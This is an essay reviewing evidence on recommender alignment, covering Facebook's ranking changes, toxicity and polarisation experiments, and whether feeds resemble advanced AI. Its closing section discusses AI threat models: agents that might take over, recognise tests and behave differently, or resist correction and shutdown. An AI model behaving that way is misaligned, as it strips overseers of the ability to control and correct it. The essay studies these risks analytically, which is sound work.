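In one experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. The most important of these terms had demoted clickbait and "ad farms" (roughly, pages that exist to show advertisements). After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than other users and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time fell 0.5%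 after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

These cases support Vendrov's view. The companies learned something that a short test would have missed, and the better feed turned out to be in their interest.

Companies also still lack a lot of knowledge. A ranking formula can have hundreds of terms, and there is no consensus on how to find the weights that keep the most users in the long run. Testing the possible weights would take many large, long experiments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts, but one of them reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with users' real answers. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention, although Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for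 this.

Much of the paper relies on what platform employees were willing to share, so some caution is appropriate. A larger problem is that retention measures whether people come back, whatever their reasons, so a user who can't stop scrolling counts the same as one who finds the feed useful. Companies have a reason to remove clickbait, which eventually drives people away, but that reason doesn't extend to harms that users tolerate or that fall on other people.

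### What Facebook did with what it knew

Facebook's demotion of news, which Vendrov cited as evidence, was part of a larger change. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would promote "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family and show fewer posts from publishers and businesses. By the end of the month, he said, the company's efforts had cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day (The Quint). That is about 5% of the billion hours a day that Vendrov and Nixon gave for 2017. In *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, Huddleston (2018) wrote that the company touted the drop as a sign that the change was working.

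*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* article based on leaked internal documents, reported that Facebook had another motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The change looks like what Vendrov predicted, a company giving up engagement for the sake of its users, but Facebook was accepting less time on its platform in order to keep users, much like the platform in the invented example. In tests that August, the change slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. This motive is consistent with the public explanation, since Zuckerberg said at the time that he expected the change to be good for the business in the long term.

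The problem was how Facebook measured "meaningful" interaction. To judge the change's success, it gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, then multiplied these points according to how the people involved knew each other. Later in 2018, the head of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained to Facebook about what the new ranking rewarded. He cited a BuzzFeed post about things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If all of those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multipliers.

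Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were adapting to the new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Users did not seem much happier. In surveys that summer, many said that the quality of their feeds had declined. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. Another internal test found that 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction.

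At first, the problem was mostly a lack of knowledge. A former employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together and did not understand how the change might backfire. But by 2019 its staff had identified part of the cause and were proposing fixes.

The new ranking boosted a post if it predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight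 to predicted comments and shares on political posts. The company's head of ranking said that the downsides of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

Zuckerberg may have thought he was protecting users by refusing to lower MSI, which was supposed to measure what they valued, but the evidence makes this less likely. By 2020, Facebook's user surveys, staff memos and own well-being study suggested that the measure wasn't working as intended. Hagey and Horwitz also report, based on the documents, that Zuckerberg did not want to pursue the wider fix if it reduced engagement.

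*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a similar case from the same year. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would consider "bad for the world". When the company demoted those posts in early tests, users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. According to an internal summary, the results were good except for the drop in visits, which led the team to try a different approach.

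This is close to a direct test of Vendrov's claim, because Facebook had a working metric and scaled back its use when it reduced engagement. The test is imperfect because Vendrov was talking about a metric of value to the user, and people may enjoy posts they consider bad for the world. The loss might also have reversed in a longer experiment, as it did with clickbait. But recommender alignment also covers society's goals, so a company willing to adopt only a metric of what users want for themselves would leave that part of the problem unsolved.

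In a letter quoted by ABC News (2021), Zuckerberg said Facebook had made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, and asked whether a company that put profits over people would do that. He also called it illogical to claim that Facebook deliberately promoted angry content for profit because, he said, advertisers don't want their ads next to it. *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple* (Vanian, 2021) reports that he complained on an earnings call of "a coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents". A whistleblower did choose which documents to leak, journalists chose which to quote, and a memo by one manager may not record everything her boss considered.

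The company also made an argument much like Vendrov's in a statement published by CBS News, *Facebook's response to 60 Minutes' report, "The Facebook Whistleblower"*. It said that if any research had identified an exact solution, the industry, governments and society would have solved these problems long ago. That may be true of an exact solution, but Stepanov proposed a partial fix that had already worked for civic and health information, and the obstacle to extending it was that it might reduce engagement.

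### Who decides what gets researched?

A company's incentives influence what its researchers study, so knowledge and incentives are not as separate as the 2019 debate treated them. *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) investigated Facebook's efforts to make its AI more responsible. Introducing an interview with Hao, Numlock News suggested that the company's focus on rooting out algorithmic bias may have led it to ignore more important problems with the algorithms that make its money. If so, Facebook lacked knowledge about its feed partly because it had assigned its experts to other problems.

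Hao also wrote that Facebook discarded new models that reduced engagement too much, and deployed and monitored the rest. Some loss was acceptable, since the clickbait terms survived despite slightly reducing engagement at first. But under a rule like this, better research helps users only when it finds improvements that reduce engagement by less than the limit, and it does not raise the limit.

Employers can also control who publishes research, as Vendrov and Nixon's employer did with the 2021 paper. Both thought research was the bottleneck, but they needed the company's permission to put their names on the paper. Stray and colleagues didn't name the employer or give its reason, and many companies restrict what their staff publish, so this is weak evidence of bad intent.

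Better metrics can still help employees who want to change their company. Cunningham and colleagues write that staff can reword a survey until they find an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. A manager who can't win an argument by calling a post harmful may win it by showing that users dislike it. This supports Vendrov's argument, although he had a somewhat different kind of validation in mind.

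### Do toxic posts make money?

Outside researchers can measure the incentive more directly by changing what people see and recording what they do. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group of participants. Text counted as toxic if, roughly, three in ten people would call it toxic, and the extension hid about 7% of what the group would have seen.

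Time on Facebook fell by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. By the earlier formula, a platform would need about 10% more users to make up for losing 9.2% of its minutes, and 37% more to make up for losing 27% of its advertisement views. Those gains are far larger than any reported at the 2024 workshop from a ranking change.

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a platform made this change for everybody. The participants were heavy desktop users, and most came through advertisements on Twitter. The experiment lasted only six weeks, whereas Facebook's clickbait result reversed over two years. The people the participants talked to also saw their usual content. The treated group posted less toxic content themselves, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so a platform-wide change would reduce toxicity further. The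 experiment can't show whether that would attract people or bore them.

People who spend less time on a cleaner feed are not necessarily worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues then measured how much people would have to be paid to read similar posts in future. They found some evidence that people wanted more for reading a hateful post than a similar neutral one, but profanity made no significant difference. So people may click on hateful posts out of curiosity even though they would rather not see them, while some of what a toxicity filter removes is harmless or even entertaining. In the abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision, the researchers still conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing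 engagement.

Zuckerberg's point about advertisers matters here because a platform could afford to lose views if advertisers paid more for a cleaner feed. The paper's evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that advertisers may react little to toxicity. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers said they worried about what their brands would appear next to. The price of a thousand advertisement views fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. Many things besides toxicity affect those prices, so they don't isolate its effect.

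A reduction in harm can also be hard to separate from a loss of engagement. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment in India, found that its intervention led people to share fewer toxic posts, more because they viewed fewer posts overall than because they became less likely to share the toxic ones they saw. A remedy that works mainly by reducing use of a product is particularly unattractive to the company that runs it.

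But the trade-off may depend on how a platform reduces toxicity. Northwestern University (2026) described an experiment by its researchers with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, around the 2024 presidential election. For eight weeks, each participant had a feed that ranked posts by predicted engagement, one that showed the newest posts first, or one that was diversified by demoting toxic posts and people who post a great deal. According to the university, the diversified feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment of the platform. But enjoyment does not directly bring in revenue as advertisement views do, so the result does not show that a company would make the same change.

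### Would subscriptions or competition change the answer?

The Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay argued that Netflix's incentives were different. Netflix sells subscriptions, so it has a financial reason to maximise the number of subscribers rather than the time they spend watching. If people pay for what they want, the engineer wrote, then Netflix ought to be aligned with what they want.

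The invented platform shows why this could matter. Suppose it charges each user 6 cents a day and shows no advertisements. The old feed earns $60 a day as before, but now the better feed increases revenue:

| | Users | Minutes per user | Revenue from advertising | Revenue from subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 1,000 | 30 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Better feed | 1,010 | 29.1 | $58.78 | $60.60 |

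The engineers have the same knowledge under both business models, but only the subscription business has a reason to use it.

The engineer admitted that the argument was theoretical, and there are reasons to doubt it. People forget to cancel subscriptions. Cancellations are also rare and slow to appear, so a company may go back to using viewing time as a proxy for satisfaction. Another commenter remembered that Netflix's recommendations had once focused almost exclusively on predicting how users would rate films, which had made good films much easier to find. The commenter thought that Netflix had since moved to less aligned metrics. This is one customer's impression, but it suggests that charging for subscriptions does not guarantee a feed that customers prefer. Netflix has also added a cheaper plan with advertisements since the 2019 discussion, so it is no longer purely a subscription business.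 Subscribers also have no reason to pay for reducing harm to other people.

Competition might change the incentives too. One commenter suggested that recommenders behave badly because each has a near-monopoly over its own content, so users have nowhere better to go. Vendrov instead saw the platforms as competing for people's time, and said that a monopoly might be better because it would not have to join a race to the bottom.

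Carvalho's 2022 toy model supports the commenter who wanted more competition, under some strong assumptions. Its simulated users repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. Users tend to copy neighbours who are doing well, and a user stuck with a cheat can ask a recommender for a new partner. The "aligned" recommender suggests people who cooperate. Engagement is measured by the number of requests for new partners, so a recommender can increase it by introducing users to cheats, which leads them to ask again.

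About 6% of users ended up cooperating when everyone used a recommender that stood in for an engagement maximiser, compared with 52% when everyone used the aligned recommender. Carvalho then let users switch recommenders. When 90% started with the engagement maximiser and 10% with the aligned recommender, the engagement maximiser's share fell to 44%, and 47% of users ended up cooperating. An engagement maximiser that started with 10% of users did not spread among people who found new partners through their existing neighbours.

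But this result follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. Users switch by copying the recommender of a neighbour who is doing better in the game, so competition rewards whatever makes users better off. Real people can't easily see whether a friend's feed is improving that friend's life, and they may choose a platform because it is more exciting. In the toxicity experiment, people whose feeds had toxic posts removed spent 22% more time on a set of other sites, mostly social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleaned up its feed could therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals that hadn't, as Vendrov's race to the bottom predicts.

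Switching is also easier in the model than on a real platform. Carvalho's simulated users keep their neighbours when they change recommender, but a person who leaves Facebook leaves behind the friends who stay. Competition would work as it does in the simulation only if people could choose a different recommender without leaving the network.

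## How much harm do ranking algorithms cause?

The argument about incentives assumes that feeds do enough damage to be worth fixing. In 2021 Shah wrote that he had not found very good arguments for the common worries that recommenders are addictive or create filter bubbles, in which users see mostly things they already agree with. He had looked only at widely read articles, and acknowledged that less famous ones might contain better arguments.

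One essay that Shah criticised, by Vendrov and Nixon, described recommender-driven software as "extremely addictive", with side effects that included harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalisation. The essay cited four links for this. Two were to news articles, which Shah ignores on principle. The third was to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, which if anything described people using Facebook to keep up their relationships. The last was to a paper on phones and cognitive capacity, and Shah asked why anyone should blame recommenders for that when email could just as easily be the cause. He added that many of the supposed problems seem to be older than recommenders.

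An interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies, did not persuade him either. The interviewer pointed out that WhatsApp, a messaging service, had no advertisements or recommender, so it acted as a control group, but it still had bad effects. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said it was causing mass lynchings, which he seemed to treat as support for his case. But if rumours can lead to lynchings on a service without ranking, better ranking would not have prevented them.

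Vendrov largely accepted the criticism that prompted the essay's 2021 correction. He said he had come to the same view of the evidence over the previous year and should have made his uncertainty clearer. But he thought some changes would do good even if recommenders caused no particular problem. His examples were optimising for what users think on reflection, letting people instruct a feed in ordinary language, and letting researchers see how it works.

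Shah replied that each could go wrong. A company might collect too few reflective judgements, so that its model makes errors on unfamiliar posts and recommends ones that encourage suicide. People might use the ordinary-language interface to look for proof that their opponents are terrible, and become more polarised. Researchers might find a gender bias in the system, and the company might respond to the bad publicity by dropping recommendations altogether. In his view, someone who can't name the problem they are solving has little idea whether a change will help or hurt.

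These are only stories, but Vendrov had no better evidence for his more hopeful ones. They also show a weakness in the appeal to scale. When a feed has a billion users, a mistake reaches as many people as an improvement, so scale is a reason to act only for someone who knows whether the change will help or harm.

Shah's standards for journalism were less reasonable, since Facebook's internal tests of its own ranking became public through a newspaper and outside academics could not have run them. He also would not defer to specialists, because he suspected they had entered the field after hearing the same weak arguments. That suspicion is a fair reason to check their work, but not to ignore it.

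His objection also applies to much of the ethics critique. A critic who says that Facebook profits from dividing people has to show that its feed divides them, and so does an engineer who wants to fix the division. Lerman presents growing polarisation and poor mental health among the young as results of misaligned ranking, but her explanation matters much less if ranking contributes little to either. The objection has less force against the argument about legitimacy, because a company can lack the right to govern people even if it does them no harm.

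Experiments since then have measured different things. A ranking formula can change what people see without changing how they feel, or make them briefly angry without changing what they believe. Its effects on a whole society over several years are a separate matter and much harder to measure.

### What do feeds put in front of people?

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, to form a chronological feed. Participants then rated all the tweets, shuffled together.

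The engagement feed scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the chronological feed on both partisanship and hostility to political opponents, and 0.47 higher on anger. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. The standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the chronological feed vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would move an average tweet to about the 59th percentile.

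Users didn't particularly want this. Overall, they rated tweets in Twitter's engagement feed slightly higher than those in a feed of the newest tweets, by 0.06, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal tests had nonetheless found that the engagement ranking kept people on the site longer.

The comparison covers only the top of the feed at one moment. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. The comparison probably also understates the algorithm's total effect, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and those accounts then appear in the chronological feed.

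Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that showed each person the ten tweets they most wanted to see out of about 20. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also had fewer tweets from political opponents. A larger pool of tweets might have included more civil ones from the other side, but the result still poses a difficulty for recommender alignment, because a feed that gives people what they say they want could be more pleasant for them without improving public debate.

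The researchers then broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones. The tweets shown were much less hostile to opponents, and users did not see more of their own side. The tie-break worked because somebody had decided that hostility was bad, which the users' ratings alone did not establish.

Epstein and colleagues used a different test on X in September and October 2024. They had a language model label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition, caring or security, and compared these labels with the values that 715 American users said they held. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement and −1 perfect opposition. Users' own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with the values that X's ranking promoted.

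The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, for whom the correlation was −0.23, compared with −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

Replies may explain some of this. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. If a ranking formula gives replies a large weight, users who argue with posts they dislike may therefore be shown more of them, which would make replies a clear case of a bad proxy. However, the analysis of people's own engagement used only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

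Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recorded the first 100 posts that several hundred people would have seen in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
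| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The political balance changed much less than the amount of news. More than half of the posts from news organisations disappeared, and posts from activists and entertainers replaced them.

Meta's algorithms reduced the amount of political content users saw, whereas X's increased it. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. Those on Facebook saw less uncivil content, as critics of ranking would expect, but users on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Shah's warning applies here, since a campaigner who had persuaded Meta to switch off its ranking would have reduced uncivil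 content on Facebook but increased content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

The evidence that YouTube's recommendations cause harm is weaker. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through links from other sites and through their own subscriptions. These findings cast doubt on an earlier popular claim that the recommendations led people down "rabbit holes" to extreme political videos. Gauthier and colleagues cite research on YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles.

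### Do people feel worse?

Milli and colleagues asked participants how each tweet made them feel. Tweets from the engagement feed made them angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and slightly sadder, more anxious and happier. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. They reported these reactions immediately after reading each tweet.

A field experiment on X found that such feelings fade. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for a week. When asked in the feed how angry they felt on a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts answered about 5 points lower, and people who saw more answered about 5 points higher. Sadness changed in the same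 direction, by about 4 points. But when the researchers asked at the end about emotions over the whole week, they found no significant differences.

In a seven-week experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on life satisfaction. People can dislike much of what they read without becoming less satisfied with their lives.

None of this settles whether social media harms adolescents' mental health. Anxiety, depression and self-harm have become more common among young people, and girls have been worse affected. Lerman cites meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, that consistently associate heavier use of digital platforms with poorer mental health. She acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media is a cause. Unhappy teenagers could be spending more time on their phones, or something else, such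 as trouble at home, could lead to both.

Even if researchers showed that two hours a day on Instagram makes a 14-year-old more anxious, they would still have to determine whether the cause was the order of the posts, the photographs themselves, comments from classmates or lost sleep. The best evidence Lerman cites about ranking is research on short-video platforms suggesting that recommenders show more videos about extreme dieting to users already at risk of eating disorders. This could plausibly hurt those users, and averages over thousands of adults could easily miss the harm. But the research measures what vulnerable users see, and a separate study would have to establish how much sicker the videos make them.

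### Do feeds change political views?

Most of the political trials measure affective polarisation, which is dislike of political opponents as people rather than disagreement over policy. A common measure is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100.

Guess and colleagues report that people given chronological feeds in the 2020 Meta trial spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw very different content. Researchers measured their attitudes for up to three months and found no significant effect on affective polarisation. Related trials on the same platforms reduced reshared posts, showed people less content from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements, and also found no effect on polarisation.

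Switching an algorithm off may not reveal what it did when people first used it, so that result may be less favourable to Meta than it looks. Suppose a feed makes new users 5 degrees colder towards the other party within a month, and they stay that way. A trial that recruits people who have used the feed for years and gives half of them a chronological one would find no effect, because both groups would already be 5 degrees colder and would remain so. A trial that gave the feed to half of a group who had never used it would find an effect of 5 degrees.

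Gauthier and colleagues tested both switching X's algorithmic feed on and switching it off. X let users choose between a chronological and an algorithmic feed, and about a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

Switching the algorithm off changed none of the political attitudes measured. Switching it on moved views of policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 55th percentile. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have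 a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

The asymmetry probably arose because people who tried the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from everyone a user follows, so these people would still have seen the activists' posts after switching to it. This mechanism could also explain Meta's null result, although nobody has run the matching experiment on Facebook.

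People who had chosen the chronological feed may also be unusual. They were slightly older than the rest, more likely to have been to college and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for differences like these left the results much the same, but the researchers can't rule out a difference in personality. They also had to rely on most participants' own reports that they had kept to the assigned feed. The effects seem to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

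Calling this shift a harm needs a further argument, since people also change their minds when they read a newspaper. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarisation, and at least for the people who switched it on, the null result here can't be explained by effects the algorithm had before the trial began. The study therefore supports the argument about power better than the argument about polarisation, because one company's ranking moved some people's political opinions in one direction and the company's owner could have chosen a different ranking.

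Piccardi and colleagues did change affective polarisation, but they used their own ranking. They recruited 1,256 American users of X in July and August 2024, during the presidential campaign. They used a language model to check each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. About one in ten posts in participants' feeds qualified. After three days without changes, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

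After a week, people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than their comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each change to about three years of the long-run trend in American politics, which makes the effects sound larger than the scores alone do.

The estimates are also imprecise. For the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Reducing exposure by 91% had an effect of about the same size as increasing it by 23%, which is odd if each hostile post does a similar amount of damage. With intervals this wide, one effect could be much larger than the other. The extension also worked only in a desktop browser, and the study excluded people with very little politics in their feeds.

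Together, the two experiments on X suggest that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents, but that X's algorithm in 2023 did not add enough of them, compared with a chronological feed, to have a measurable effect. The platform had changed by 2024, so this reading is tentative.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports a larger trial, which tested whether rankings designed for social benefit would work over a longer period. The team assigned 9,386 desktop users to a control group or to one of five alternative rankings, which changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 American election. One alternative added news, and another favoured "bridging" posts, which appeal to people on both sides of a divide.

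On average, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X, and they reported more negative experiences on social media.

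In *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford called the benefits modest but real. He suspected that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief and used the site more. Stray told him the team did not know why the platforms differed.

Even "modest but real" may slightly overstate the finding. The trial's registration (Beknazar-Yuzbashev 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) lists at least seven primary outcomes, including polarisation, mental health, support for partisan violence and political knowledge. One result below the usual 5% threshold is weaker evidence when a team has tested seven outcomes than when it has tested one. However, an average over five rankings could hide one that works well.

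Experiments outside real platforms can produce clearer results. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an online experiment with American participants, in which simple changes to how an algorithm selected content affected what people came to believe. A controlled experiment like this can show whether an effect is possible, but not how large it would be in a real feed full of jokes, family photographs and sport.

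### What do these experiments miss?

All the field trials changed the feeds of only a small part of a platform's users, in some cases a few thousand or fewer per treatment, and left everyone else's feeds the same. They therefore can't detect the effects that ranking has by changing what people write.

Suppose a platform starts rewarding angry posts, and politicians respond by writing angrier ones. A researcher then gives half the people in a trial a chronological feed. Both groups follow the same politicians and read the same angry posts, so the trial may find little difference between them, even though the ranking has made politics angrier for everybody, including people with the chronological feed.

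There is some evidence that ranking influences what people post, since political parties adapted their posts to Facebook's 2018 ranking. Milli and colleagues also point out that the trial on Meta's platforms did not cover this influence. The effects of real ranking on society could therefore be larger than any of these trials suggest.

Effects that trials can't detect could also be small. Politicians attacked one another long before Facebook, and Shah's complaint about armchair reasoning also applies to a mechanism that nobody has measured. A critic who explains every null result by pointing to such effects has made the theory impossible to test. One way to test it would be to change the ranking for whole regions or countries and compare what people there write as well as what they read, but only a platform or a government could arrange that.

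A small average effect, such as a reduction of 0.03 standard deviations, hardly matters to one person but could matter in total if a platform applied it to hundreds of millions of people. Vendrov and Nixon used the same reasoning when they multiplied a guessed improvement of 1% by billions of hours. The reasoning is more persuasive here because the figure comes from a randomised trial. But multiplying an estimate does not make it more certain, and nobody knows whether the effect would last, grow or fade if everyone had the new feed.

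### Which harms come from ranking?

Ranking is only one part of a platform. Users also choose whom to follow, read what those people post, see how many likes each post gets and can share it with thousands of others. Ranking causes a harm if the harm would be smaller had the platform ordered posts differently and kept everything else the same.

Several of the measured effects pass that test. On Twitter, engagement ranking showed people angrier and more hostile posts than a chronological feed would have, including political posts that they said they did not want. On X in 2023, ranking replaced posts from news organisations with posts from activists and entertainers, led some people to follow conservative activists and changed some of their opinions. Ranking also increased the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, although extra time is a harm only if people would rather have spent it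 on something else.

Ranking designed to reduce hostility can slightly reduce affective polarisation. But replacing existing algorithms with chronological feeds has not reduced it on any platform where researchers have tried this, so the trials do not support the claim that these algorithms are a main cause of affective polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less politically polarised. Switching to a chronological feed had no such effect in a separate experiment. Deactivation removes the ranking, but it also removes friends, arguments, groups and the habit of checking. The difference between the results suggests that much of Facebook's effect came from the platform as a whole, though the two experiments took place two years apart. Some of the difference may still be due to ranking, if its early effects persist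 after people switch it off.

WhatsApp is the clearest case of harm without ranking. Its users could forward a false rumour to every group they belonged to without any recommender promoting it. A limit on forwarding might help, but it would have to come from changing the messaging service, not from improving a recommender's objective.

Researchers have not agreed on how much social media harms adolescents' mental health, let alone how much of that harm comes from ranking. Limits on night-time use or on contact from strangers could help teenagers whatever the cause, so these measures may not have to wait for an answer, but an engineer who wants to help by changing the ranking needs to know how much harm it does.

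## Are recommenders too unlike superhuman agents to teach us about them?

Work on recommenders could help align more capable AI, as Vendrov and Nixon hope, even if the average feed is only mildly bad for people.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that work on recommenders would help much with aligning advanced AI. Shah thinks advanced AI is hard to align because it can plan, which recommenders can't do. He also thinks that anyone who cares about advanced AI should work on it directly. Christiano worries instead that people will judge the long-run technical problem by what companies do with today's products. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

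### Do recommenders plan?

According to Shah, the core feature of alignment is that the AI system "deliberately and intentionally does things" and makes plans in situations it has not met before. He expected little of the work on recommenders to carry over to such systems, because recommenders do neither.

The weighted sum that ranks X's feed illustrates his point. The software never calculates whether showing a user three dull posts tonight would make them more receptive to an angry one tomorrow.

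In comments on his post *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022), Christiano described the kind of system that worries him. It is deployed as an agent, meaning that a computer executes the text it produces as commands, and it chooses those commands to bring about some outcome. If people have limited control over which outcome it pursues, it may tend to take over, because doing so is an effective way to achieve many different outcomes. To judge whether a model like GPT-4 was dangerous, he would ask first whether it could take over if it tried, and then whether its training might lead it to try. The first question is enough to rule out a ranking formula, which plainly could not take over.

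Vendrov called this the real crux of his disagreement with Shah. He replied that a small but increasing fraction of recommenders use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise reward over a sequence of actions. He was sure that these systems could produce complex new sequences of actions to pursue an objective. They also constantly encounter new situations, unlike systems in the toy environments that alignment researchers often use.

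Shah asked how he knew, and thought it was more accurate to say that most systems that learn this way repeat what worked in the past. He saw possible exceptions only in the largest projects, such as AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which learned to play board games, Dota 2 and StarCraft II.

They may have meant different things by "new". Suppose a recommender has learned that people who watch a sad video stay longer if a funny one comes next. It then pairs a sad video that nobody has seen before with a new funny one. Each such sequence is new and serves an objective, but the system is using the same strategy each time. If the platform added live shopping, a planner could work out how to use it to keep people watching, whereas this recommender would have to learn by trial and error whether shopping helped.

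Vendrov gave no evidence that recommenders can plan in this more demanding sense. Shah gave no evidence that they can't, but the burden of proof was on Vendrov because he had made the confident claim. A recommender that learns to change its users would be worrying even if it only repeated tactics that had worked before, but it would still be a poor model of an agent that plans.

Planning is also only one of the relevant properties. The table compares a typical engagement-ranked feed with the hypothetical superhuman agents that alignment researchers fear.

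| Property | Recommender | Feared agent | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Usually scores posts by predicted reactions | Works out long sequences of actions towards a goal | Fails for ordinary ranking, disputed for reinforcement learning |
| Generalisation | Meets new posts and users, but always does the same task | Copes with unfamiliar kinds of task | Partly |
| Knowledge of being trained or tested | No sign of any | May recognise a test and behave differently afterwards | Fails |
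| Resistance to correction | Engineers can change the weights | May try to stop people from changing its goal or switching it off | Fails |
| Range of actions | Chooses and orders items | Runs code, persuades people, acquires resources | Fails |
| Whether the owner wants the behaviour | Often yes, though not with early clickbait | No, since a takeover would also disempower the owner | Holds only for cases like clickbait |
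| Objective omits something people value | Yes | Probably | Holds |

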